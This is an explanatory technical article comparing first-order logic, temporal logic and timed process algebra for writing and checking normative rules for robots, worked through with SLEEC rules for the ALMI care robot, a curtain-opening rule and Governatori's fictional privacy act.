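# Choosing a formalism for machine-checkable rules for robots: first-order logic, temporal logic and process algebra compared

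## Rules for robots and the questions asked of them

A normative rule for a robot specifies what the robot must or must not do in a given situation. It may come from a statute, an ethical principle, a safety standard or good manners. Software can check the rule once it is written in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and a mathematically defined meaning. Researchers then ask whether the rules are sound as a set and whether a given robot obeys them. They work on both questions with three families of formalism: first-order logic, temporal logic and process algebra.

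### A care robot and three of its rules

ALMI is a prototype care robot named after the project that built it, Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a running example. The hardware is PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm, and its job is to support a person at home who has mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding the user of the steps, and it calls for emergency support if the user is lying on the floor or a fire breaks out.

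*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) reports simulated tests of path planning for such a robot, and *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) reports later trials on a real TIAGo in a home-like setting. Those trials concerned safe movement around a person, whereas the rules below govern when the robot should speak, call for help or hold back. Calinescu and colleagues write these rules in a notation called SLEEC, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

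- R1: `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`. At the scheduled meal time the robot has ten minutes to tell the user, but it puts the reminder off if the user is busy with something personal.
- R2: `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`. This rule has no exceptions.
- R3: `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. To this the authors attach an exception for a user who does not agree to the call: `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. In that case the robot must refrain from calling for four minutes.

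(The list of rules gives the ban in R3 as four minutes, while the discussion of the rule in the same paper speaks of three. A tool would go by the listed wording.)

R3 also shows how stakeholders develop such rules. They start from a principle, here respect for human autonomy. They then choose an observable proxy for it, the user's assent, and tie that to the robot's ability to recognise what the user says.

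### Why reading the rules is not enough

Each of the three rules looks reasonable alone, but R2 and R3 can conflict if the smoke alarm sounds soon after a fall. A careful reader might notice this among three rules, but larger rule sets are harder to check by hand. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) examines a fuller ALMI rule set with 39 rules over 41 events and 15 measures, which makes 741 pairs to compare. Even comparing every pair would miss some faults. In one of the paper's smaller examples, a rule about opening curtains is superfluous only because two other rules together already require the curtains to be opened in time.

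The way people write these rules adds to the difficulty. Lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, engineers and users contribute to the same set with different priorities, and Feng and colleagues point out that even a single author can create a conflict by drawing on competing norms. Exceptions and time limits multiply the cases a reader has to follow. In nine case studies, mixed teams used Feng and colleagues' tool on 233 rules and found 62 issues, or roughly one for every four rules. That count includes both harmless duplicates and outright contradictions, so it is better evidence of how common faults are than of how dangerous they are.

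Harmless redundancies are easy to find in publicly available rule sets. In the Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar* rule set, written for a self-driving car, rules R22 and R23 are identical and both forbid recording people without their consent. The stakeholders marked R23 for deletion after the machine analysis. Contradictions are more serious, because no robot can satisfy contradictory rules and any effort spent verifying one against them is wasted. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a prerequisite for verification, but acknowledges that what seems obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as a requirement.

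### The parts of a rule

An event is something that happens at an instant. It may come from outside the robot, such as a smoke alarm going off, or be the robot's own act, such as placing a call. A measure is a value the robot can read when it needs it. The value may be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. By convention, event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter.

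*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure as a query whose answer is always immediately available. This is a considerable idealisation, since `humanAssents` stands for an exchange with someone who may just have fallen. The paper's example of an indirect measure is a user's distress, which a robot might infer from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. A formal check assumes the reading is correct, so a robot that misjudges whether the user agreed can follow R3 exactly and still do the wrong thing.

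The word `within` sets a time limit, which is the deadline for a required action or the duration of a prohibition. Every prohibition in the language must have a time limit, because a single trigger could otherwise disable an action permanently.

A defeater is an "unless" clause. It can cancel the response or replace it with another. For example, R1 replaces the announcement with a later reminder, and R3 replaces a duty to call with a duty not to call. A rule may have several defeaters, and if more than one applies, the outermost (the last one written) prevails.

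None of the three ALMI rules has a fallback, which the language introduces with `otherwise`. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, a firefighting drone that starts its camera near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds, otherwise it must fly home. A fallback takes effect because a deadline has passed, whereas a defeater depends on the values of the measures when the rule was triggered.

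People do confuse these constructs with everyday English. Rule R13 for the self-driving car requires it to stop at a red light "unless" the light is not red, in which case it should take new input. The author presumably meant that the car should wait until the light changes, and a comment in the file notes that "unless" stands in for "until". Under the semantics that Feng and colleagues give the language, the exception can never apply, because the rule is triggered only if the light is red and the exception is checked at that same instant.

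### Traces: what a rule accepts and rejects

To settle such points, a formal language must define exactly what it means to obey a rule. The definition usually relies on a trace, an ordered record of events, measure values and times. Feng and colleagues define a trace as a finite sequence of states. Each state holds the set of events occurring at that point, a value for every measure and a time, and the times strictly increase from one state to the next. Here are two traces for R2, without measures because the rule uses none.

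| Minute | Obeys R2 | Breaks R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` |
| 1 | `CallEmergencySupport` | no event |
| 2 | no event | no event |
| 3 | no event | `CallEmergencySupport` |

In the right-hand trace, the breach occurs at minute 2, when the time runs out, and the late call does not undo it. A call at exactly minute 2 would have been in time, because the definition includes the deadline in the permitted period. A trace with no smoke alarm obeys R2 whatever else happens in it.

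Whether a robot obeys a rule with conditions depends on measures as well as on events and their times. A fall at minute 0 followed by a call at minute 1 obeys R3 if the user assents at the time of the fall, and breaks it otherwise. A log must therefore record the robot's readings of `humanAssents`, as well as its actions, to show whether the robot kept R3.

A trace may also end too early to show whether the robot fulfilled a rule. Suppose a trace ends at minute 1, after an alarm but before any call. The robot has not fulfilled R2, but it has not violated it either, since a minute remains. Feng and colleagues handle this with a second definition, which covers only whether a violation has occurred up to a given point.

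A rule set accepts the traces that obey every rule in it, so each kind of fault can be defined precisely. A rule is redundant if deleting it would not add any accepted traces. It is in vacuous conflict if every trace that triggers it breaks some rule. A situational conflict, which is harder to spot, occurs when the robot can reach a situation without breaking a rule but every continuation from there breaks one. The set is insufficient if it accepts some behaviour the stakeholders meant to prevent, and over-restrictive if some behaviour the robot needs for its purpose appears in no accepted trace.

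### What each check needs

Calinescu and colleagues divide a project into five stages: specifying the robot's capabilities, eliciting the rules, checking the rules for faults, building them into the robot and verifying that it complies. Checks at different stages need different inputs.

A team can check the rules for conflicts and redundancy before any robot exists, because these checks need only the rules. To check for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, someone must also write down the unwanted and essential behaviours. The self-driving car's file lists twelve unwanted behaviours, called concerns, and eight essential ones, called purposes. One concern is that the car drives off although the user has not said yes. A tool can test the rules against every listed concern, but it cannot add one that nobody thought of.

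Checking compliance also requires a model of the robot. In SLEEC-TK, the software described in *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), ethicists and lawyers can run the rule checks from their own file, but the compliance check needs an engineer to build a model first in RoboChart, a diagram language that describes robot software as state machines. A positive result covers every behaviour of the model, including ones no tester would have tried, but it applies to the physical robot only as far as the model is accurate. Tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, which removes one source of error but would not fix a faulty fall detector.

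Checking behaviour uses a log of what the robot did or live data while it runs. It needs no model, and its result applies to the actual machine. Calinescu and colleagues envisage live checks as guardrails, which monitor events and block an action that a rule forbids, such as an emergency call that the user has declined. These checks cover only situations that occur, so a month of logs without a breach of R2 is weak evidence that the robot obeys R2 if the smoke alarm never rang.

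### Three methods of checking

A satisfiability checker takes a set of formulas and either returns an example that makes them all true or reports that none exists. For rules, the example is a trace. Either result can indicate a problem, depending on the query. If an engineer asks for a trace that obeys all the rules and triggers R3, and none exists, the rules conflict. If the engineer asks for a trace that obeys all the rules but contains an unwanted behaviour, and one exists, the rules have a gap. A lawyer can learn little from a report that no trace exists, so the tool described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) analyses the solver's proof of that result and produces a readable diagnosis of the cause.

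Model checking takes a model of a system and a property the system should have, and searches all the model's possible behaviours. It either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model that breaks the property. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) distinguishes this from the deductive approach, which describes the system itself in logic and proves that the property follows. The well-known problem with exhaustive search is state explosion, in which the number of states can become too large for the computer to handle as the model gains components and data.

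A refinement test compares two processes, one describing what is allowed and the other describing the system. The test succeeds if the first process allows every behaviour of the system, and otherwise it returns a behaviour that is not allowed. Getir Yaman and colleagues adapt the test to normative rules by ignoring events that the rule does not mention, so ALMI may fetch pasta between an alarm and a call without failing R2. The values of the measures used in the rule must still match in both processes.

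The terms overlap in practice. FDR, the program that performs these refinement tests, is also called a model checker because it too searches exhaustively. For choosing a formalism, the distinction that matters is whether the requirement is written as a formula or as another process.

### Three families of formalism

First-order logic describes objects and their attributes using "for every" and "there is". Written this way, R2 requires that for every smoke alarm there is an emergency call whose time is between the alarm's time and two minutes later. Time is a number attached to each object. Feng and colleagues use a variant called FOL*, in which each occurrence of an event is an object with a time stamp, and the solver looks for a collection of such objects that satisfies all the formulas.

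Temporal logic describes a sequence of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and its formulas don't have to name points in time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes the order of states, so the simplest version of R2 in LTL is that a call eventually follows every alarm. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to the operators and can express that the call follows within two minutes.

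Process algebra describes behaviour as processes that engage in events. SLEEC rules use tock-CSP, a timed version of Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) in which an event named "tock" marks the passing of one time unit. With a unit of one minute, R2 becomes a process that waits for an alarm, allows at most two tocks before the call, and then returns to waiting. Imposing two rules at once amounts to running their processes in parallel, because an event on which the processes synchronise can happen only if both are ready for it.

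## One rule written in first-order logic, temporal logic and process algebra

A robot that helps people to dress has to deal with curtains. If the user asks the robot to open them, it should do so within a reasonable time, unless the user is not yet decently dressed. Feng and colleagues write the rule like this:

`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

The rule is a useful example because it combines a trigger, a response, a deadline, a measure and an exception. It is weaker than it looks, because the exception cancels the robot's duty to open the curtains when the user is underdressed but does not forbid the robot from opening them.

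Before translating a rule, Feng and colleagues rewrite it in a normal form without `unless`. They move the exception into the trigger as a negative condition, which gives `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`. If an exception has its own response, as in ALMI's rule about a user on the floor, the normal form has two rules, one for each value of the condition. In this form, whether the exception applies is decided when the request is made, but people can also mean other things by "unless".

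### The rule in FOL*

FOL* gives each event name its own class of objects, whose time stamp is an attribute called `time`. Attributes hold integers or truth values. A separate class of measure records has a `time` and one attribute for each measure, here `underDressed`. With shorter names, the formula that Feng and colleagues give for the curtain rule is:

```
∀ r : OpenCurtainRequest .
    ( ∃ m : Measures . ( r.time = m.time ∧ ¬ m.underDressed ) )
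    ⇒ ∃ c : OpenCurtain . ( r.time ≤ c.time ≤ r.time + 30 )
```

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". A colon comes before an object's class, and a dot comes before one of its attributes. So for every request r, if some measure record m has the same time stamp and shows that the user is not underdressed, there must be an opening c 0 to 30 minutes after the request.

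In the formula's grammar, a term is an integer, a variable, an attribute, a sum of terms or a term multiplied by a fixed integer. Formulas are built from comparisons of terms using "and", "not" and the two quantifiers. The grammar does not allow one attribute to be multiplied by another, so the arithmetic stays linear.

One solution of this formula has a request at minute 1, an opening at minute 3 and a measure record for each of those minutes, with `underDressed` false at minute 1. Every object has a true-or-false attribute, `ext`, that marks whether the object exists in the solution, so the solver can vary the number of requests and openings.

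The formula alone would permit two measure records for the same minute, one in which the user is dressed and one in which the user is not, so Feng and colleagues add an axiom that records with equal time stamps must have the same values. If a request has no matching record, the formula above creates no duty, because its condition is false. The general translation in the same paper requires a record at the time of every trigger, so the same request makes that formula false. The two versions give the same result on complete traces, in which every state has a value for every measure, but could give different results on a log with missing records.

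### The rule in temporal logic

Temporal formulas are built from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in each state. The curtain rule needs `req` for the request, `open` for the opening and `und` for an underdressed user. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) builds LTL from the ordinary logical connectives and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"), and derives F ("eventually") and G ("always") from these. LTL formulas describe an infinite sequence of states.

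| Formula | True at position i when |
|---|---|
| `X φ` | φ is true at position i + 1 |
| `φ U ψ` | ψ is true at some position j, at i or later, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j |
| `F φ`, short for `true U φ` | φ is true at i or at some later position |
| `G φ`, short for `¬F¬φ` | φ is true at i and at every later position |

The simplest LTL version of the rule drops the deadline:

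```
G( (req ∧ ¬und) ⇒ F open )
```

A robot that opens the curtains next week satisfies this formula. No finite log can ever show a breach of it either, since the opening may still be to come. MTL restores the deadline by attaching an interval to the operator:

```
G( (req ∧ ¬und) ⇒ F[0,30] open )
```

The subformula `F[0,30] open` is true at time t if `open` is true at some time from t to t + 30 inclusive. Tumova and colleagues define the bounded operators for signal temporal logic (STL), a related logic for continuous quantities such as a robot's distance from an obstacle. `φ U[a,b] ψ` requires ψ to hold at some moment between a and b time units from now, and φ to hold at every moment until then.

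They describe MTL either as LTL with intervals, interpreted over timed words, or as STL restricted to true-or-false propositions. In a timed word, each state has a time, which may be a whole number of minutes, making time discrete, or a real number. A continuous signal has a value at every instant, and its time is dense, meaning that there is always another instant between any two.

Plain LTL has no intervals, but it can count steps. With one state per minute and ∨ for "or", the thirty-minute rule becomes:

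```
G( (req ∧ ¬und) ⇒ ( open ∨ X( open ∨ X( open ∨ … X open ) ) ) )
```

The formula has 30 nested X operators, so it checks the minute of the request and each of the thirty minutes after it. Its meaning depends on how an engineer turns a robot's behaviour into a sequence of states. In the construction that Tumova and colleagues present first, a new state begins only when some proposition changes its value, so thirty X operators would mean thirty changes, however long they take. The formula needs one of the other constructions they mention, in which the engineer samples the robot at fixed intervals. Klimek (2026) notes more generally, in *A Hierarchy of Composition Procedures for Logic-Based Workflow Patterns*, that X depends on how time is divided into steps, whereas formulas without X keep their truth value when a state repeats.

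### The rule in tock-CSP

Getir Yaman and colleagues turn each rule into a process with two parts. A Trigger process waits for the triggering event, and a Monitoring process then enforces the response. With one tock per minute, their equations give the following for the curtain rule. (They number the inner processes; `Duty` and `NoDuty` are plainer names for them.)

```
Rule       = Trigger ; Monitoring ; Rule

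Trigger    = OpenCurtainRequest → Skip
             □ OpenCurtain → Trigger

Monitoring = let    Duty   = 30 ◀ ( OpenCurtain → Skip )
                    NoDuty = Skip
             within 0 ◀ ( underDressed?v →
                          if v == true then NoDuty else Duty )
```

The semicolon runs processes one after another, and `Skip` ends immediately. The first line therefore waits for a trigger, enforces the response and starts again. An arrow means "first this event, then that process", and by itself it lets any amount of time pass before the event. The box □ is a choice that the environment makes. In `Trigger`, a request leads to monitoring, while an unrequested opening leads back to the start, because the rule doesn't restrict such openings.

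The triangle ◀ sets a deadline. `30 ◀ P` allows at most thirty tocks before P does something visible, and `0 ◀ P` allows none. The question mark reads a value, so `underDressed?v` stores the current reading in v. With the deadline of zero, the process must take the reading before the next tock. In CSP, `let` and `within` mark local definitions, so this `within` is unrelated to the one that sets a time limit in a SLEEC rule.

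Suppose a dressed user asks at minute 0 for the curtains to be opened, and the robot opens them at minute 25. The trace is `OpenCurtainRequest`, then the reading `underDressed.false`, then twenty-five tocks, then `OpenCurtain`. If the robot does nothing, the rule process accepts thirty tocks and refuses the thirty-first. A robot model that lets time continue has a trace with thirty-one tocks. The rule process has no such trace, so the refinement test reports a missed deadline.

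Replacing the `unless` clause with `and not underDressed` in the trigger changes the process slightly, but the duty stays the same for this rule. The reading moves into `Trigger`, and `Monitoring` simplifies to `30 ◀ (OpenCurtain → Skip)`.

### What counts as thirty minutes

The time stamps in FOL* are integers, and whoever writes the rules decides what one unit means. An hour without events adds nothing to a solution, which needs objects only for events and measure readings. In tock-CSP the model checker has to step through every tock, so the choice of unit affects the size of the model. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest either a very short fixed tock, such as a millisecond, or the greatest common divisor of all the periods in the rules. Their own tool simply uses one tock per second, so the curtain deadline becomes 1,800 tocks instead of 30. The LTL formula likewise grows to 1,800 nested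 X operators, while in MTL only the number in the interval changes.

Larger time units make the model smaller but the deadline less precise. Suppose the tocks fall on the full minute, the request comes at 10:00:20 and the curtains open at 10:30:40. The delay is 30 minutes and 20 seconds, but only thirty tocks occur in that time, so the process accepts the opening. FOL* also accepts it if the log rounds times down to the minute, while MTL with real-valued times rejects it. A deadline counted in tocks can therefore allow a response that is up to one unit late.

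The error would matter to hardly anyone with one-second tocks, but it can be large when the tock length is the greatest common divisor. If the curtain rule is the only rule in the file, the divisor is thirty minutes and the deadline is one tock. A request made just after a tock may then wait almost an hour, because the process only requires an opening before the second tock after the request.

The formalisms also differ in how they order events that share a time stamp. In Feng and colleagues' traces, events within a state have no order, and one trace their tool produces has both the request and the opening at time 0. The rule counts that opening as a response, even if the curtains actually opened a few seconds before the user asked. A tock-CSP trace always puts one event before the other, so if the curtains open just before the request, the robot still has to perform its duty.

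A bigger discrepancy concerns rules with no time limit, such as `when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain`. Feng and colleagues leave out the limit when it is zero, so in their normal form this rule requires the curtain to open at the instant of the request. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' semantics, the same rule produces the process `OpenCurtain → Skip`, which will wait indefinitely. The version without a limit is therefore stricter than the thirty-minute rule under the first semantics and looser under the second. This difference can change which of two rules is judged redundant. Getir Yaman and colleagues discard a drone rule with no deadline because a rule with a two-second deadline covers it, but if the missing deadline meant zero, the two-second rule would be the redundant one. It would be safer for a team using both tools on one file to write out every limit.

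### Patients, rooms and readings

The curtain rule has a single, unnamed user. In a care home, the robot should open the curtains in the room of the person who asked. FOL* can express this by giving requests and openings a `room` attribute and adding one condition to the formula, `c.room = r.room`. The quantifiers already range over all requests, so the same formula works for any number of rooms. Feng and colleagues chose FOL* partly because it suits requirements over unbounded time and data.

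LTL has only propositions. For a fixed list of twelve rooms, an engineer can write `req1` to `req12` and copy the formula twelve times, but no LTL formula covers a list of unknown length. First-order temporal logic adds the missing quantifiers:

```
∀p G( (req(p) ∧ ¬und(p)) ⇒ F[0,30] open(p) )
```

Here p stands for a person, and the temporal operators work as before. This more expressive logic has weaker tool support. Klimek names two provers for it, TeMP and TSPASS, and both handle only fragments of the logic.

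CSP processes can carry data too. An event may include a value, as `underDressed.false` does, and an engineer can run one copy of a process for each member of a set. But FDR explores the possible values one by one, so every type must be finite. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate a `numeric` measure as an integer, so the engineer must choose a range. They also let rule authors leave a constant, such as an alarm deadline, unset until deployment, but the model checker needs a value, so they use 3 in their example. They expect measures with more complex data types to be a challenge.

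Much of this power is unavailable to people who write SLEEC rules. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' published grammar, events and measures have names but no parameters, so a rule writer cannot refer to "the person who asked". An engineer who needs the care-home version has to write it directly in FOL* or in one of the other formalisms.

A deadline can depend on a reading. Suppose the robot should open the curtains within a period the user has set, stored in a measure called `patience`. The normal form that Feng and colleagues use allows measures in a time limit and evaluates them when the trigger occurs, so the upper bound in FOL* is `r.time + m.patience`. MTL intervals have fixed endpoints, so an author would need a separate formula for every possible value. In tock-CSP, the deadline and delay operators accept a numeric expression, so a process could read the value and count down from it,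 again within a finite range.

### A prohibition and a fallback

Feng and colleagues also use a contrary rule, which forbids the robot to open the curtains for thirty minutes after a request: `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`. It makes little sense as a care rule, but it has the same trigger as the original, so only the response changes in each encoding.

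```
FOL*       … ⇒ ∀ c : OpenCurtain . ¬( r.time ≤ c.time ≤ r.time + 30 )
MTL        G( (req ∧ ¬und) ⇒ G[0,30] ¬open )
LTL        G( (req ∧ ¬und) ⇒ ( ¬open ∧ X( ¬open ∧ … X ¬open ) ) )
tock-CSP   Monitoring = Wait(30)
```

In the three logics, the ban is written like the duty, except that "there is an opening" becomes "no opening", "eventually" becomes "always" and "or" becomes "and". The process changes more, because `Wait(30)` contains no reference to the curtains. It lets thirty tocks pass, accepts nothing else in the meantime and then ends.

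The stakeholders could extend the original rule with a fallback that requires the robot to call for support if it cannot open the curtains: `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes otherwise SupportCalled within 10 minutes`. The ten minutes start when the thirty run out, so the robot must call between minutes 30 and 40.

```
FOL*       … ⇒ ( ∃ c : OpenCurtain . ( r.time ≤ c.time ≤ r.time + 30 )
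               ∨ ∃ s : SupportCalled .
                   ( r.time + 30 ≤ s.time ≤ r.time + 40 ) )
MTL        G( (req ∧ ¬und) ⇒ ( F[0,30] open ∨ F[30,40] call ) )
tock-CSP   Monitoring = ( OpenCurtain → Skip )
                        ▵30 ( 10 ◀ ( SupportCalled → Skip ) )
```

The operator ▵30 is a timed interrupt. If the process on its left has not ended after thirty tocks, the process on its right takes over. The LTL version uses "or" to join the earlier chain of thirty X operators to a second chain, which starts thirty steps after the request and checks eleven successive minutes for the call.

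If the fallback had its own exception, both semantics would evaluate that exception when the thirty minutes expire, using the readings at that moment. The user may have dressed or undressed since making the request. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a duty counts as violated at a state whose time is exactly the deadline, and the fallback starts from that state. A sparse log that jumps from minute 29 to minute 35 has no such state, so on a literal reading it fails the rule even if the robot called for support at minute 35. The MTL formula does not require a state at exactly the deadline.

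The formalisms differ more deeply in how they treat a call for support made at minute 12 for an unrelated reason. In FOL* and MTL, the call neither breaks the rule nor counts as the fallback. In tock-CSP, the process refuses the call, because `SupportCalled` is one of the rule's events and the process offers only `OpenCurtain` and the passing of time during the first thirty minutes. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe the same effect in a drone example, where a rule blocks an alarm because the alarm is among the rule's events but the branch in force does not mention it.

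### Two requests, twenty minutes apart

A user who gets no response may well ask again. Suppose a dressed user asks at minute 0 and again at minute 20. The FOL* formula for the prohibition begins "for every request", so each request starts its own ban. The first ban runs from minute 0 to minute 30 and the second from minute 20 to minute 50, so the robot may not open the curtains until minute 51. The MTL and LTL formulas give the same result because G applies the condition at every state.

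The tock-CSP answer below is the author's derivation from the published equations, not an output of the tool. After the first request, the user is dressed, so the rule process becomes `Wait(30)`. At minute 20 it has accepted twenty tocks and has ten left. `Wait` accepts only tocks, and `OpenCurtainRequest` is among the rule's events, so the process refuses the second request. The rule therefore rejects any behaviour in which the user asks again before minute 30, whatever the robot then does with the curtains. The second request does not extend the ban to minute 50.

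| Behaviour (user dressed throughout) | FOL*, MTL and LTL | tock-CSP, one tock per minute (author's derivation) |
|---|---|---|
| Request at 0, opening at 30 | rejected | accepted |
| Request at 0, opening at 35 | accepted | accepted |
| Requests at 0 and 20, opening at 35 | rejected, because of the opening | rejected, because of the second request |
| Requests at 0 and 20, opening at 51 | accepted | rejected, because of the second request |

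In the first row, the formalisms differ on whether the ban includes minute 30. The logics include it, whereas `Wait(30)` ends with the thirtieth tock, so the robot may act before the next one. With one-second tocks, the difference shrinks to one second. Even so, the thirty-minute duty and the thirty-minute ban contradict each other in FOL*, while in tock-CSP a robot can satisfy both by opening the curtains right after the last tock of the ban.

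The last row is more troubling, because the robot does exactly what the rule requires and the fault comes from a user repeating a request. Some of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules have triggers that are likely to recur. One forbids a firefighting drone from flying home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The process derived the same way from this rule also refuses a second alarm during those five minutes, which nobody can have intended.

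The tool may accept behaviour that the equations forbid. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the automated compliance test compares the robot with a weakened version of the rule process that allows additional events. If those events include repeated triggers, the second request would pass. A team can check this by running an example with two requests before relying on the result.

An engineer could also repair the process by hand, but duties and bans need different repairs. For a duty, the process can ignore further requests until the curtains open, because one opening before the earliest deadline satisfies every request made so far. For a ban of fixed length, the process must restart its count at each new request. Otherwise the robot could open the curtains at minute 35, which the first-order and temporal logic versions forbid.

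### From temporal formulas to first-order formulas

A standard translation explains why the MTL and FOL* versions of the curtain rule resemble each other. It replaces each temporal operator with a quantifier over points in time and states the order of those points explicitly. Klimek gives the translation for the untimed operators. In the following lines, t is the present moment and `Next(t,u)` means that u comes immediately after t.

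```
F φ at t      ∃u ( t ≤ u ∧ φ at u )
G φ at t      ∀u ( t ≤ u ⇒ φ at u )
X φ at t      ∃u ( Next(t,u) ∧ φ at u )
φ U ψ at t    ∃u ( t ≤ u ∧ ψ at u ∧ ∀v ( t ≤ v < u ⇒ φ at v ) )
```

Each proposition becomes a predicate of time, so `open` turns into `Open(u)`, "the curtains open at u". Applied from the inside out, the translation takes the deadline-free rule to

```
∀t ( (Req(t) ∧ ¬Und(t)) ⇒ ∃u ( t ≤ u ∧ Open(u) ) )
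```

The definition of the bounded operator adds the deadline by putting the condition `u ≤ t + 30` next to `t ≤ u`. The result is close to the FOL* formula, but its quantifiers range over moments and treat an event as a property of a moment, whereas those in FOL* range over events and treat the moment as an attribute of the event. An event in FOL* can therefore have further attributes, such as the room or the person who asked.

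The translation lets an engineer write a property in temporal logic and give it to a general first-order prover. Klimek warns that a translated property may be in a form that provers handle badly. "Until", for example, needs one quantifier for the moment when the wait ends and another for all the moments before it.

A theorem by the logician Hans Kamp covers the opposite direction, from first-order logic to temporal logic. It applies to temporal logic with "until" and its past-time counterpart "since", and to first-order logic that allows quantifiers over moments, the order relation < and predicates with a single argument, such as `Open(u)`. Within these limits, the two languages can express the same properties of a moment. Klimek states the result for linear orders in general, but the theorem as usually given requires an order without gaps, such as the integers or the real numbers, and fails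 for the rational numbers.

Kamp's theorem covers much less than the formalisms compared here, although people sometimes cite it as proof that first-order and temporal logic are equally expressive. The first-order logic it covers has no arithmetic. If time runs in whole minutes, this hardly matters for the curtain rule, because thirty successive steps can express the deadline, as they do in the LTL version. If time is dense, the order of moments does not determine how far apart they are. Doubling the length of the timeline preserves the order but turns a 25-minute delay into a 50-minute one, so no formula that uses only the order can distinguish a robot that meets the deadline from one that misses it. MTL and a first-order language with addition can both express this distinction.

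The theorem also doesn't cover data. A predicate such as `Open(u)` has one argument, a moment, but a rule about every patient needs at least a second argument for the person. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that LTL could replace FOL* in the care home. The equivalent temporal formula it guarantees may also be vastly longer than the first-order original.

A process with a few states can require a response to every second request and ignore the others. LTL cannot express that rule because it cannot track whether the number of requests so far is odd or even. By Kamp's theorem, a first-order formula that uses only the order of moments cannot express it either. LTL can require that the curtains open eventually, but the trace comparison that Getir Yaman and colleagues use cannot enforce a duty without a deadline. Their process, `OpenCurtain → Skip`, accepts any number of tocks before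 the opening, so it also accepts a robot that never opens the curtains.

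## Exceptions, permissions and breached duties

A formula or a process accepts some traces and rejects others, so "the robot must call for help" becomes "the robot calls for help in every accepted trace". This translation loses very little for a deadline or a speed limit. But laws and house rules also cover what people should do after someone has broken a rule and what they may do if they wish, and both are hard to express as a set of accepted traces.

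### A broken rule and a permission

Suppose a care home forbids its robot to enter a resident's bedroom, and adds that a robot that has entered anyway must alert a nurse within five minutes. The second duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning a duty that arises only when someone breaches another duty. In MTL the two rules are:

```
G ¬enter
G( enter ⇒ F[0,5] alert )
```

No trace that satisfies the first formula contains an entry, so the second formula is automatically true in all of them. Deleting the second rule would therefore add no accepted traces, so a checker would list it as redundant under the definition used for rule sets, although it is the only rule that covers a robot already in the bedroom. The same happens in FOL*. Both formalisms also reject a robot that enters and alerts the nurse, just as they reject one that enters and does nothing.

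A rule writer can avoid this by merging the duty and its remedy into one rule, as the `otherwise` clause does for missed deadlines. A robot that enters and alerts the nurse satisfies the merged rule, but its entry no longer counts as a breach. A planner could then choose to enter whenever the penalty for an alert is lower than the penalty for staying out.

Permissions cause a different problem. Suppose the robot may enter if the resident has called for help. A permission doesn't rule out any trace, so the engineer has to add it as a condition to the ban on entering, `G( enter ⇒ called )`. This works until another rule depends on the permission, such as a rule that the robot may use its camera only where it is permitted to enter. Permission to enter is not an event in the trace, so the engineer must write `called` in the camera rule instead, and must remember to change both rules if the home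 later allows entry for another reason.

### Governatori's argument against LTL

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, built a legal example from these two ingredients and used it to question whether LTL can represent real norms. He pointed out that obligations differ from other constraints because people can violate them without making the system inconsistent. His fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian privacy principles, has three sections:

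- An organisation must not collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- An organisation must not collect medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the breach of collecting it, but the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, all agreed when Governatori put the case to them, though he calls this only a "pseudo empirical validation".

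To write the act in LTL, Governatori used G for prohibitions. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition. The negation of `G ¬pers` ("never collects personal information") is `F pers`, so he used F for permissions. With `order` for the court order, `med` for collecting medical information and `destroy` for the destruction, the act becomes:

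```
¬order ⇒ ( ¬pers ⊗ destroy )
order ⇒ F pers
G ¬pers ⇒ G ¬med
F pers ⇒ F med
```

The new operator ⊗ expresses compensation. `φ ⊗ ψ` is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. Governatori needed it because G includes the present moment, so the obvious way to describe a breach, `G ¬pers ∧ pers`, can never be true.

The organisation's behaviour satisfies all four formulas. It destroyed the personal information, which satisfies the first, and the second does not apply without a court order. The third is true because the organisation collected personal information, which makes the formula's condition false. The fourth is true because the organisation collected both personal and medical information. The behaviour is therefore compliant under LTL, and the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies because the organisation illegally collected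 personal information.

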